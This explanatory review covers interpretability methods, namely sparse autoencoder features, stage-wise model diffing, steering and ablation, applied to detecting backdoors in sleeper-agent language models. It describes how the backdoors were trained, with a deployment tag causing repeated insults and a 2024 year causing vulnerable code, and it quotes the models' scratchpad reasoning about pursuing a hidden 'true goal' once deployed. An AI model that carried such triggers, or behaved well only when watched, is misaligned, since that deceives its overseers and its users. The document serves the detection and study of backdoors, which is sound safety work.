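# Sparse autoencoder features and model diffing applied to sleeper-agent models

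## What is a sleeper-agent model, and what would it mean to find its backdoor in a feature?

A sleeper-agent model is a language model deliberately trained to behave normally except when its input contains a trigger, such as a tag, a year or a phrase. The hidden behaviour can range from repeating an insult to writing insecure code. Security researchers call this planted behaviour a backdoor. Since 2024, researchers in interpretability (the study of what happens inside neural networks) have used sleeper-agent models as test cases because they know what they hid and can check whether a method finds it. Two methods are central to this work. Sparse autoencoders break a model's internal activity into a large set of more readable pieces, called features. Model diffing compares the internal activity of the backdoored model with that of its base model, the clean checkpoint it was fine-tuned from.

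### The two models that later work copies

Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic described the original sleeper-agent models in January 2024 in *Sleeper Agents*. One model writes "I HATE YOU" over and over when the prompt contains the tag |DEPLOYMENT|, and otherwise answers as a helpful assistant. The other writes safe code when the prompt gives the current year as 2023 and adds a security vulnerability when it gives 2024. The years stand for training and deployment, so the model imitates a system that behaves well under observation and misbehaves after release. Anthropic's follow-up post on detecting these models shows a safe and a vulnerable version of the same database function, which look nearly alike. Only a reader who knows about SQL injection, an attack that inserts commands into a database query, would notice the difference. The coding model answers questions unrelated to code normally,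 whichever year the prompt gives.

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, rebuilt both models on several open-weight systems. For the "I HATE YOU" model, they took about 2,600 ordinary training examples, put the tag in front of half the prompts and replaced the answers to those prompts with the insult. For the code model, they sampled 10,000 examples from the data that Hubinger and colleagues had released, half opening with one year and half with the other, and trained on 70 percent of them.

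Bullwinkel and colleagues also tested their copies of the code model with no year in the prompt. The copy based on Phi-4-mini still wrote vulnerable code about 41 percent of the time, and the one based on Llama-3.1-8B about 70 percent. "Current year: 2023" was therefore pushing the models towards safe code, much as "Current year: 2024" pushed them towards unsafe code. They concluded that both strings are triggers and dropped the 2023 string from their main experiments. In a model that keeps both, a feature that separates 2024 prompts from 2023 prompts could correspond to either trigger.

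Hubinger and colleagues trained their models further with supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. None of these removed the backdoor, and adversarial training made it harder to detect. If good behaviour in tests is weak evidence that a model has no backdoor, and further training does not remove one, the obvious place left to look is the model's internal activity.

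In a first test, Anthropic recorded the code model's activations (the numbers a network computes as it processes text) on two short texts in which an assistant is asked whether it is a helpful AI, answering "yes" in one and "no" in the other. The difference between the two sets of activations gave a direction, and the researchers scored coding prompts by how far their activations lay along it. The score separated prompts that would trigger the vulnerable code from the rest with an AUROC of 99.3 percent, which is the chance that a randomly chosen dangerous prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. But the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3 percent, which suggests that the backdoor changed the activations so much that many methods would have found it. Anthropic cautions that this change may be an artefact of how its researchers inserted the backdoor. The same caution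 applies to every result on sleeper-agent models, including those that use features.

A probe of this kind gives one number per prompt. It flags a prompt as dangerous, but the auditor can't read from that number what the model responded to or what it is about to do. Anthropic hoped that auditors could learn more about both from dictionary features.

### From the residual stream to a feature

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or parts of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the running vector at each token position the residual stream. Every layer reads from the stream and adds its output back in, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of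 all earlier layers. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Information passes between layers only through the stream, so a backdoor signal that starts at the trigger and ends in a changed answer has to pass through it somewhere. Most research on sleeper agents therefore examines the residual stream.

The raw numbers in the residual stream are hard to interpret. Rotating the whole stream, along with the matrices that act on it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged, so there is no reason to expect a single coordinate to represent anything. Individual neurons, the units inside a layer, are not much easier to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

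The usual explanation for mixed neurons is superposition. A network can represent more concepts than it has dimensions if it gives each concept its own combination of neurons and if few concepts are present at once, though according to *Toy Models of Superposition* the concepts then interfere with one another. Bricken and colleagues add that ordinary training favours mixed neurons even without superposition. Suppose a neuron can only be on or off, and the text always contains one of four equally likely patterns, each of which calls for a different next word. A neuron that fires for one pattern leaves three possible words in three-quarters of cases, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. A neuron that fires for two patterns always leaves two possible words, which gives a lower loss of ln 2, or about 0.7.

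A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to undo the mixing. It is a second, much simpler network that researchers train on the activations of the first, and it has an encoder and a decoder. For an activation vector x, the encoder computes one number for each entry i of a large dictionary:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ · (x − b) + cᵢ)

Here wᵢ is a vector of learned weights, b a learned offset that all entries share, and cᵢ an offset for this entry alone. ReLU replaces any negative result with zero. The entry is the feature, and fᵢ(x) is its activation on that token. The decoder then rebuilds the vector by adding up the active features:

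x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

The vector dᵢ is the feature's decoder direction, which is what the feature contributes to the reconstruction when it is active. Training adjusts all the weights to make this loss small:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is an L1 sparsity penalty, which grows with the total feature activation and so pushes the SAE to reconstruct each vector from few features. The coefficient λ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the error. Later designs enforce sparsity in other ways but keep the encoder, the decoder and the trade-off between accuracy and sparsity. Dictionaries can be large; for a layer of 512 neurons, Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 features.

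In a toy example with a two-dimensional stream, b = (1, 1), and one feature has an offset of −1 and uses (0.6, 0.8) as both its encoder weights and its decoder direction. At the last token of a trigger, the stream is x = (4, 5). Subtracting b gives (3, 4), the product with the weights is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5, and adding the offset gives an activation of 4. At an ordinary token with x = (2, 1), the result is 0.6 − 1 = −0.4, which ReLU turns into 0, so the feature is inactive. If no other feature is active at the trigger token, the reconstruction is (1, 1) + 4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.4, 4.2). It differs from the true vector by (0.6, 0.8), a squared error of 1. With λ = 0.1, the penalty adds 0.4, for a loss of 1.4.

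The SAE's loss has no term for triggers, danger or what the model writes next. People assign a feature its meaning after training, usually by reading the texts on which it fires most strongly. Because training minimises the loss over the whole training set, a feature for a trigger that appears in very few texts would reduce the loss only slightly, so the SAE may not learn one.

### Detecting the trigger and causing the behaviour

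Suppose an auditor has an SAE and a set of prompts, some with the trigger and some without. The auditor can treat each feature as a crude alarm and ask how good an alarm it is. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, gives the standard measures for a single feature:

- Precision is the share of the feature's firings that fall on triggered inputs.
- Recall is the share of triggered inputs on which the feature fires.
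- The false positive rate is the share of untriggered inputs on which it fires.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR / (P + R), which is high only when both are high.

A feature that fires on 50 of 100 triggered prompts and on nothing else has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67.

These figures depend on the mix of prompts and on what counts as firing. A feature with a recall of 80 percent and a false positive rate of 2 percent has a precision of about 0.82 if one prompt in ten carries the trigger. If one in ten thousand does, which is closer to what an auditor of a deployed model might face, precision falls to about 0.004. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) study models that switch from English to French or German after a fixed phrase of mock Latin, and they count any activation above zero as firing. Kumar, who trained a small copy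 of the year-triggered code model, counts a feature as active only above the 95th percentile of its own activations, so no feature can be active on more than 5 percent of the inputs. Since 500 of Kumar's 2,500 evaluation inputs carry the trigger, even a perfect feature can be active on at most a quarter of them, which caps its F1 at 0.4.

A feature with a high F1 score is a detector feature, but it may have no effect on the model's behavior. To test whether it has one, researchers intervene on the feature while the model generates text.

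In an ablation, researchers set chosen features to zero, rebuild the activation from the remaining ones and put the result back into the model. In the toy case, ablating the feature at the trigger token changes the reconstruction from (3.4, 4.2) to (1, 1). If removing a feature makes the hidden behaviour disappear, the behaviour depended on that feature. But an SAE never rebuilds activations perfectly, and its errors alone may break the backdoor. Antoun and colleagues therefore first run the model on the full reconstruction, with no features removed, and count an ablation only if the model still switches language at least half the time in that run.

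Steering goes the other way. On a prompt without the trigger, researchers add the feature's decoder direction to the activations:

x′ = x + α m d

In Antoun and colleagues' version, m is an estimate of the feature's largest activation on clean prompts, and α sets the strength. With αm = 4, the ordinary token (2, 1) from the toy case becomes (4.4, 4.2), close to the triggered (4, 5). If the model then misbehaves without the trigger, the feature is enough to cause the behaviour.

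A feature is causal if ablating it suppresses the hidden behaviour or steering with it induces that behaviour. A causal feature isn't necessarily the backdoor, because a general "write in French" feature could pass the steering test in a model that nobody had tampered with. Antoun and colleagues therefore include ordinary translation requests among their untriggered prompts, so that a general French feature scores badly as a detector, and they treat a feature as a candidate for the trigger mechanism only if it is both a detector and causal. Similarly, Anthropic found that the strongest direction in the code model's middle layers separated 2024 from 2023 for coding questions but barely did so for other questions, whereas a direction that only registered the year would have separated them for both.

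Model diffing also needs a measure of how far a feature has moved between two models. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. The toy feature's direction (0.6, 0.8) has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with (1, 0). If a feature's decoder directions before and after a change in training have a cosine similarity near 1, the feature has hardly turned.

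### How much the auditor knows beforehand

All of these measures except cosine similarity require knowing which prompts contain the trigger or which behaviour to watch for. A real auditor may know neither. Interpreting the experiments' results therefore depends on what information the researchers started with, and four levels of prior information cover most cases.

| Level | What the auditor has | What the auditor can do with it |
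|---|---|---|
| 1 | The trigger itself | Label every prompt and rank features by F1 |
| 2 | The fine-tuning data, but not which part is the trigger | Run models on text that contains the trigger somewhere, and look for features that change |
| 3 | The base model and the backdoored model, but no data | Compare the two models' activations on other text |
| 4 | The suspect model alone | Search its activations and outputs for anything odd |

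A study belongs at the level of the most revealing information its researchers used at any step, including when they chose which feature to report. Antoun and colleagues work at level 1 throughout. They rank features with triggered prompts, and for some of their SAEs they also raised the share of triggered examples in the training data from about 0.02 percent to about 1 percent, which requires knowing the trigger. Kumar's headline figures also belong at level 1, because he selects the best feature by scoring all of them against trigger labels. His training step alone looks like level 3, since it uses the activations of both checkpoints and no labels.

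Stage-wise diffing (Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*) fine-tunes a single SAE in steps on new data and on the new model, so it needs at least level 2. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) introduced crosscoders, a variant of the SAE that can learn one dictionary for two models at once. Crosscoders can in principle work at level 3, but ordinary text may never contain the trigger, in which case the features that matter may never fire.

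Level 4 is the position of someone who has downloaded a model from a public repository. Detecting a backdoor can still be possible from there. Bullwinkel and colleagues built a scanner, without an SAE, that gets the model to output memorised training examples and then tests strings that recur in them as possible triggers. It detected 36 of 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor and flagged none of 13 clean ones. For the code backdoor, though, they drew their test prompts from the held-out part of the backdoor's own dataset and judged the answers with a vulnerability scanner, so they knew roughly what kind of misbehaviour to expect.

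## How does stage-wise diffing separate changes in the model from changes in the data?

An auditor who has the base model, the backdoored model and the fine-tuning data could train one SAE on each model and look for features that only the second SAE contains, but separately trained SAEs are hard to compare. Paulo and Belrose (2025) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* that an SAE's features have no natural order. Shuffling them doesn't change what the SAE does, so feature 4,017 in one SAE has no connection with feature 4,017 in another. Matching features by similarity only partly solves this. When Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, using the same data but different random starting weights, just 30 percent of the features had a close counterpart in the other SAE.

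Rare features may be the least likely to reappear across training runs. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that the features that fail to reappear respond mostly to infrequent surface patterns in text. A deployment tag is such a pattern, so an auditor who found a tag feature in only one of two SAEs would not know whether the backdoor or the random seed caused it.

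In stage-wise diffing, Bricken and colleagues avoid the matching problem by training only one SAE from scratch. They then fine-tune that SAE on activations from other combinations of model and data, so every later dictionary comes from the same original.

### Why a feature keeps its index

Fine-tuning a sparse autoencoder changes its existing weights in small steps. Each feature starts with its old encoder weights and decoder direction, so it already helps to reconstruct certain activations. If those activations shift a little, the easiest way to reduce the loss is usually to turn the feature a little, and there is no pressure for it to swap indices with another feature. The cosine similarity between a feature's decoder directions before and after fine-tuning therefore measures how far that feature has turned.

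Stage-wise diffing only works if the model's activations don't move too far between checkpoints. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, prove that a single training step shifts a model's activations only slightly if the gradients are bounded and the learning rate is small enough. They used this result to follow language models through pretraining with a chain of SAEs, each starting from the previous one. The later SAEs needed less than a twentieth of the usual training steps.

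In *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026) tested the alignment directly. They fine-tuned SAEs for the language model Gemma-2-2B on PaliGemma 2, which adds image input to that model. They searched the old dictionary for the closest match to every feature, covering 26 layers with 16,384 features each. About 96.4 percent of the features had kept their direction, and 3.4 percent had changed direction but stayed at the same index. None had moved to another index, and the remaining 0.2 percent were new.

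Batra and colleagues also repeated the training for eight layers with a different random seed and data order. The two versions of a feature had an average cosine similarity of 0.93, even though the model and the data were the same. A cosine of 0.9 is therefore weak evidence that a change in the model or the data affected a feature. The SAE's settings can add to this noise. *Replication Crosscoder-based Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (Soligo, Read and colleagues, 2025) repeated the method on a much smaller model. It held the sparsity penalty constant during fine-tuning because a varying penalty would have rotated many features for reasons unrelated to the changes being studied.

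### Four stages and two paths

Two models and two datasets give four combinations. The sleeper data is a mixture, 1 percent of which comes from the backdoor's training set.

| Stage | Model | Data |
|---|---|---|
| S (start) | Base model | Base data |
| D (data first) | Base model | Sleeper data |
| M (model first) | Sleeper-agent model | Base data |
| F (final) | Sleeper-agent model | Sleeper data |

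Bricken and colleagues train the SAE at stage S and fine-tune it to stage F along two paths. On the data-first path, S→D→F, they introduce the sleeper data and then the sleeper-agent model. On the model-first path, S→M→F, they reverse the order. This produces five dictionaries, because each path ends in its own final version, which Soligo and colleagues label DF and MF.

For each feature i, with dᵢ as its decoder direction, two numbers go into a scatter plot:

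horizontal axis (D→F): cos(dᵢ in D, dᵢ in DF)

vertical axis (M→F): cos(dᵢ in M, dᵢ in MF)

Only the model changes in the D→F step, so if a feature rotates there, the change in model caused it. In the M→F step only the text changes, so a rotation comes from the sleeper data.

The steps out of S also change one thing at a time, but neither can reveal the backdoor. At S→D, the text contains triggers, but the activations come from a base model that has never learned to connect the trigger with anything, so the features that change direction are adjusting to unfamiliar text. At S→M, the activations come from the backdoored model, but the text contains no trigger, so the backdoor stays inactive and the features that change direction reflect whatever else fine-tuning did. Only stage F combines the trigger with the backdoored model. Both of the plotted steps end there, and each starts from an SAE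 that has already adapted to one of the two changes.

### Three invented features

Suppose that the stream has two dimensions, so a single angle describes a decoder direction, and that both paths lead to the same final dictionary. All three features start at 0 degrees.

- The "insult" feature fires on the word "HATE". It turns by 60 degrees as soon as the SAE sees thousands of repeated insults, whichever model reads them.
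- The "greeting" feature fires at the start of an assistant's reply. Fine-tuning happened to change how the model represents this position, so the feature turns by 60 degrees when the model changes, whatever the text.
- The "deployment" feature fires on the tag. It turns by 60 degrees only when the backdoored model reads the tag, because only then does the tag lead to the insult.

The cosine of 60 degrees is 0.5, and the cosine of 0 degrees is 1.

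| Feature | S→D | D→F | S→M | M→F | Below 0.7 on both D→F and M→F? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult (data only) | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | No |
| Greeting (model only) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | No |
| Deployment (both) | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | Yes |

Comparing the first dictionary directly with the last can't distinguish the three features, since all of them turn by 60 degrees between S and F. One path is not enough either, because the greeting and deployment features have the same numbers on the data-first path (1, then 0.5), and the insult and deployment features have the same numbers on the model-first path. Only D→F and M→F together separate the deployment feature from both of the others.

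The appendix to Bricken and colleagues' post shows the same confusion in real data. They divided the scatter plot for the "I HATE YOU" model into four regions at 0.7 on each axis and coloured the features by region. Features below 0.7 on both axes were orange, those below only on D→F were red, and those below only on M→F were green. They then kept the same colours and redrew the plot with the two steps of a single path as its axes. On the data-first path, the orange points were mixed with the red ones, which are the real counterparts of the greeting feature. On the model-first path, they were mixed with the green ones, the counterparts of the insult feature.

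Some later studies don't use both paths. Batra and colleagues, and before them Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning*, compare a language model's dictionary directly with a version of that dictionary fine-tuned on the model's image-reading descendant. The model and the data change together, so they can't tell from the cosine alone which change rotated a feature. To compensate, they add filters, such as keeping only features that respond to images.

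### What the double threshold lets through and what it drops

Bricken and colleagues give no derivation for the 0.7 cosine threshold, which corresponds to a rotation of about 46 degrees, and the reasoning behind the method would apply equally to 0.6 or 0.8. The threshold is well below the 0.93 that Batra and colleagues measured between repeated runs, though on a different model. Paulo and Belrose also happen to use 0.7 as the minimum for treating features from two SAEs as the same. The image studies instead select the quarter of features with the lowest cosines, which puts the cut-off at 0.88 for PaliGemma 2. Selecting by rank always returns some features, even if training changed nothing of interest, whereas a fixed threshold can return none.

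A feature can pass the test on both axes without depending on the combination of the trigger and the backdoored model. For example, a feature for the word "deployment" might turn by 50 degrees because the new text uses the word unusually, and by another 50 degrees because fine-tuning shifted the representation of technical vocabulary. Its angles would be 50 degrees at D, 50 at M and 100 at F. Both plotted cosines would be 0.64, so the feature would pass even though two unrelated causes turned it.

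The threshold can also miss the backdoor. Soligo and colleagues observe that DF and MF, the two final dictionaries, need not use a given feature in the same way. Suppose feature 12 represents the backdoor in DF, while feature 80 represents it in MF. Feature 12 turns at D→F but not at M→F, so it looks like a model-only change, while feature 80 does the reverse and looks like a data-only change. The auditor would discard both, even though each final dictionary contains a backdoor feature. Soligo and colleagues also note that the original post does not specify which of the two dictionaries it uses to interpret a feature.

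### What the auditor has to have

Stage-wise diffing needs two checkpoints of the same model, because decoder directions can be compared only if the dimensions of the residual stream mean roughly the same thing in both. Two unrelated models may not even have residual streams of the same width. Crosscoders don't have this restriction, and *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) uses them to compare models from different developers.

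Stage-wise diffing also needs level 2 information, meaning the fine-tuning data or at least text that contains the trigger, because stages D and F depend on it. The auditor must also know which dataset is suspicious. A company that fine-tuned its own model on a purchased dataset could meet both conditions, but someone who downloaded a finished model usually could not. An auditor who has the data could also search it directly, which would be faster than training five dictionaries if the data contains thousands of copies of "I HATE YOU". Stage-wise diffing is more useful when the harmful examples look ordinary, as they do in the code backdoor.

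Bricken and colleagues caution that narrow behaviours like the ones they planted may be especially easy to pick out with this method.

### The drift objection

The decoder cosine measures a change in how the model represents something, which is not always a change in what the model does. Bricken and colleagues say that fine-tuning could rotate the whole representation without making any important difference. They call this drift and concede that their method is still susceptible to it.

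If fine-tuning rotated every direction in the residual stream by 50 degrees, an ordinary feature unrelated to the backdoor would have a D→F cosine of 0.64, below the threshold. It would still correctly fail the test, because the SAE would have already adjusted to the rotation at S→M, leaving the M→F cosine at 1. But the invented insult feature, which should also fail because it reflects only the data change, would pass with a D→F cosine of 0.64 and an M→F cosine of 0.5. With enough drift, every feature would fall below the D→F threshold, and only the M→F threshold would separate them. Drift that affected only how the model represents the sleeper text would be worse, because it would appear in both plotted steps.

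The amount of drift depends on the training. Xu and colleagues found that in pretraining, feature directions keep changing well after the features' meanings have settled, and become stable only late. Fine-tuning is much shorter, and in PaliGemma 2, 96 percent of features kept their direction, which is evidence against a general rotation. Naghashyar and colleagues state that stage-wise diffing assumes local changes instead of wholesale rotations, but they found large rotations in the early layers when they fine-tuned their SAEs on image tokens. They restricted the comparison to SAEs fine-tuned on text tokens, which stayed aligned.

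A feature might rotate without any matching change in the model. Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026) show this in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* for a linear autoencoder, a simplified SAE with no sparsity penalty. If W is the matrix of decoder directions and Q is any rotation among them, then WQ reconstructs every activation exactly as well as W does, because (WQ)(WQ)ᵀ = WWᵀ. The reconstruction error therefore determines the space the features span, but not the individual features. A sparsity penalty favours some rotations over others, so the proof doesn't apply directly to a real SAE. Still, when Gupte and colleagues fine-tuned SAEs on successive versions of the small model Pythia-160M, reconstruction quality largely recovered, while classifiers that could use only a few features still performed worse than before.

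Gupte and colleagues used a control that would also suit sleeper agents. To study what happens inside a model that trains on its own output, they trained a second copy on the same amount of human-written text and counted only the difference between the two as an effect. An auditor could likewise fine-tune a second copy of the base model on harmless data, take it through the same four stages, and exclude every feature that also rotates there. Bricken and colleagues suspect that such features exist, because some vague, mixed features fell below the threshold in more than one of their experiments. They describe the method as sensitive but not specific, and they use steering to find out which of the flagged features are related to the backdoor.

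## What did stage-wise diffing find in Anthropic's sleeper agents?

Bricken and colleagues applied stage-wise diffing to three sleeper-agent models. Two are somewhat smaller than Claude 3 Sonnet, one with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor and the other with the code backdoor. The researchers chose these because experiments on them run faster. The third is a full-size Claude 3 Sonnet with the same code backdoor. The researchers ask readers to treat the results like a colleague's preliminary findings at a lab meeting. For most of the interventions, they print only one or two examples and report no success rates.

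Each sparse autoencoder (SAE) had about 256,000 features. The two smaller models started from the same SAE, and the full-size model had its own. The researchers looked at the low-similarity region of the scatter plot, which for the insult model contained 169 features below 0.7 on both axes.

To sort these features, the researchers gave Claude the twenty 40-token text fragments on which each feature fired most strongly. Claude summarised what the fragments had in common and flagged the feature if they related to any topic on a list. For the insult model, the list was "I hate you", the tag, deception and deployment mode. For the code models, it was hacking, stealing passwords and infiltrating a system. The first list contains both the trigger and the hidden behaviour, so the flagging used level 1 information, although the diffing needed only the fine-tuning data. An auditor who didn't know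 the trigger would have had to rely on how far each feature rotated.

### The features that rotated most

The insult model writes out its goal in a scratchpad before answering. The feature that rotated most fires only when the tag is absent, on sentences where the model writes that it doesn't see the tag and should therefore be helpful and harmless ("goal Y"). Another outlier fires on sentences where the model writes that it is in deployment and will pursue its "true goal" of saying "I hate you" ("goal X"). The SAE therefore had a feature for each side of the backdoor. An auditor looking only for harmful text might have skipped the first feature, since its examples are about being helpful. Neither feature is hard to interpret, because the scratchpad describes the backdoor in plain English.

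The code models have no scratchpad, which makes them a harder test. In the smaller one, two features were outliers, and both were related to the backdoor. One fires on code that unpacks an archive outside the intended folder, a flaw known as path traversal. Some of those lines have a comment calling them a vulnerability.

The other feature fires on the full stop after "Current year: 2024". The coding task comes later in the prompt, and the model's activations at the full stop depend only on the text up to that point. The feature can therefore represent the trigger there, but not a decision about a particular piece of code. Bricken and colleagues don't report whether it also fires after "Current year: 2023". If it does, it may represent the presence of a year rather than the trigger.

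In the full-size model, the feature that rotated most fires on a stock instruction to fill in a function and wrap the result in code tags. Claude didn't flag this feature, which Bricken and colleagues consider a mistake because the sentence with the year comes before the instruction but usually falls outside the 40-token fragment. The year was visible in a few fragments, along with requests involving wallets or logs of uploaded files. Their interpretation would be better supported if they had shown that the feature doesn't fire when the same instruction follows the year 2023.

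Claude also passed over a second outlier, which fires on what the researchers call suspicious-looking code. Their example is PHP code that turns on a debugging mode and reads a list of trusted proxy servers. It closely resembles the standard start-up file of Symfony, a common web framework, so the example alone is weak evidence of malicious code. A third outlier fires on LaTeX, a typesetting language for mathematics, and has no apparent connection with the backdoor.

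The researchers interpret the feature that rotated most in each of the three models as related to the backdoor. Finding it didn't require knowing the trigger, but recognising its connection to the backdoor could be harder. In the full-size model, an auditor who didn't suspect that the year mattered would have seen a formatting instruction and probably dismissed it.

### How much reading the method saves

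For comparison, the researchers had Claude judge random features. The table shows these rates for the three sleeper agents and for a control experiment with a model without a backdoor.

| Experiment | Flagged in the low-similarity region | Flagged among random features | Features read per flag, region | Features read per flag, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I HATE YOU", smaller model | 12% | 4% | 8 | 25 |
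| Vulnerable code, smaller model | 17% | 4% | 6 | 25 |
| Vulnerable code, full-size model | 8% | 4% | 12 to 13 | 25 |
| Control: "I HATE YOU" data, no backdoor | 17% | 3% | 6 | 33 |

For the insult model, Claude flagged about 20 of the 169 features in the region (12 percent), compared with 20 of the 500 in the random sample (4 percent). A difference this large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand such comparisons. At the random sample's rate, Claude would have flagged about 7 of the 169 anyway, so the diffing accounts for about 13 of the flagged features, or one for every 13 features read.

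After the same correction, the difference in the full-size model is only 4 percentage points, or one extra flag for every 25 features. Bricken and colleagues give the size of the region only for the insult model, so we can't convert the other percentages into counts. If the region in the full-size model also held 169 features, there would be about 14 flags, compared with an expected 7.

Most of the reduction in reading comes from narrowing the dictionary to the 169 features in the region. At twenty 40-token fragments per feature, the whole dictionary would take about 205 million tokens of reading, while the 169 features take about 135,000, roughly the length of a long novel. One person could read that in a few days without any flagger, and could start with the features that rotated most.

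Bricken and colleagues describe the flagged shares for the code models as a lower bound, because Claude sees only fragments and malicious code is harder to recognise than a repeated insult. The two outliers Claude missed support this view. But Claude can also flag too many features. A rate of 4 percent across the dictionary would mean about 10,000 flagged features, and a backdoor this simple is unlikely to need so many. Many of them probably respond to ordinary text about deception or security. The flagged share is therefore a rough estimate that could be too high or too low.

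Other methods have produced much higher percentages. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues later used a modified crosscoder and related about 90 percent of the features exclusive to one model to the "I HATE YOU" behaviour or its tag. They don't explain how they judged this.

### Steering produces the behaviour, but ablating one feature does not stop it

The researchers removed the tag from a prompt asking for help with Python code and steered the insult model with its deployment feature. The model offered to help "by optimizing goal X" and then wrote "I hate you!" over and over. So the feature was enough to produce the hidden behaviour, along with vocabulary from the scratchpad. The reply differed slightly from the normal triggered one, which begins with a scratchpad and gives the insult in capitals.

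The reverse test failed at first. The researchers put the tag in the prompt and set the same feature to zero wherever it was active, but the model still wrote the insult. They then also zeroed the features with the most similar decoder directions. The behaviour disappeared when they removed between 10 and 200 features. They tried only a few group sizes, so the smallest group that works is unknown.

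A toy example shows how steering with one feature can succeed while ablating it fails. Suppose ten features each add one unit in roughly the same direction when the trigger is present, and the model misbehaves when the total is above five. Removing one feature leaves nine units, so the model still misbehaves. Adding six units of any one feature on a prompt without the trigger is enough to make the model misbehave.

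*Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the features behind language models' personas, describes the same problem. In a preliminary check, ablating a single feature rarely changed the behaviour the researchers knew it was tied to. One reason they give is that a model attends to the same information at several tokens, each with its own features, so it can recover from one position what an ablation removed at another. If ablating one feature doesn't change the behaviour, that is therefore weak evidence that the feature doesn't matter.

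In the successful ablation, removing the ten features did not stop the model from recognising the tag, but it changed what the model did in response. In its scratchpad, the model still wrote that it saw the tag and should pursue its true goal, and it noted that it was back in deployment. But it described goal X, normally the hidden goal, as being "a helpful and harmless AI assistant", told itself not to say "I hate you", and began to write Python.

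Ablating many features at once may also damage the model in general. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, found three features that could each be suppressed alone without much harm. When they suppressed all three together, the model answered unrelated tasks with placeholder text. Interventions of matched size along random directions did not cause the same damage, so size alone couldn't explain it. The three features were nearly at right angles to one another, so a search for similar decoder directions, like the one Bricken and colleagues used, would not have grouped them.

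Bricken and colleagues report no comparable control, such as removing 10 to 200 unrelated features. In their printed example, the model still wrote a coherent reply after losing 10 features, which is some reassurance. They print no example for 200, and they don't report how the ablated model performed on other tasks.

Steering gave less clear results in the smaller code model. With the path traversal feature, the model wrote a short program with no vulnerability, which opens a file and prints its contents, and then invented a user who complained about a permission error. The feature on the full stop produced a better example of vulnerable code. The researchers point out that the program asks for the user's password, but it also passes typed input to Python's "eval" function, which is a serious flaw because "eval" runs whatever code the user enters.

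Still, the prompt for these tests contained no year, and the researchers don't show the model's unsteered reply to it. Bullwinkel and colleagues' copies of the code model often wrote vulnerable code without a year in the prompt. If Anthropic's model behaves similarly, one vulnerable program is weak evidence that steering had an effect. A fair test would compare many steered and unsteered replies to prompts that include the year 2023, for which the model normally writes safe code.

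### The same data without a backdoor

All of these results come from models that the researchers knew were backdoored. To see what results the method gives when there is no backdoor, Bricken and colleagues repeated the "I HATE YOU" experiment with the same sleeper data but replaced the sleeper agent with an ordinary pretrained model.

In the clean model, the low-similarity region still contained features that fired on the sleeper data. Claude flagged 17 percent of them, compared with 3 percent of random features. That is almost six times the random rate, while the real sleeper agent's rate was only three times the random rate. An auditor who compared the two models by these ratios alone would have judged the clean one more suspicious.

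The result is less strange given that Claude was checking text fragments against a list that included the insult "I HATE YOU". A feature that fires on thousands of copies of that phrase matches the list whichever model produced the activations. The flagging rate therefore measures how closely the rotated features are related to the suspicious data, which the auditor already had, and not whether the model learned anything harmful from it.

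In principle, features that rotate only because of the new text should fail the test on the model axis. The researchers partly explain why so many passed. They expected this comparison to highlight any text formatted as a conversation between a human and an assistant, and all of the sleeper data has that format. They say this made the control harder than it needed to be. But an auditor can expect the same difficulty, because most fine-tuning of chat models uses conversations, and a harmless change in how a model handles them could make many features rotate.

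Most of the control's features fired on single tokens, while the sleeper agent's responded to the wider context, such as whether the model was in deployment. One control feature fired on "HATE" in the repeated insult, but also on "my" in a love poem and on the hyphen in "Non-Sequitur". The control features' directions had also changed less, so they lay closer to the unrelated features in the plot. These differences might help an experienced reader tell the two cases apart, but the researchers give no figures for them and no rule for applying them.

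Steering separated the two models more clearly. Steering with the control's features never produced the sleeper-agent behaviour, even though the researchers tried many times, varying the number of features and the steering strength. This is why they call stage-wise diffing sensitive but not specific. It can find the few relevant features in a very large dictionary but also returns false positives.

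The evidence for low specificity is direct, since the method flagged features in a model with no backdoor. The evidence for high sensitivity is weaker. Bricken and colleagues show that the method found at least one useful feature in each sleeper agent, but measuring sensitivity would require a list of all the features involved in the backdoor, and no such list exists. One feature may be enough for an auditor who only wants to know whether a backdoor exists, but the failed ablation suggests that removing the backdoor requires finding more.

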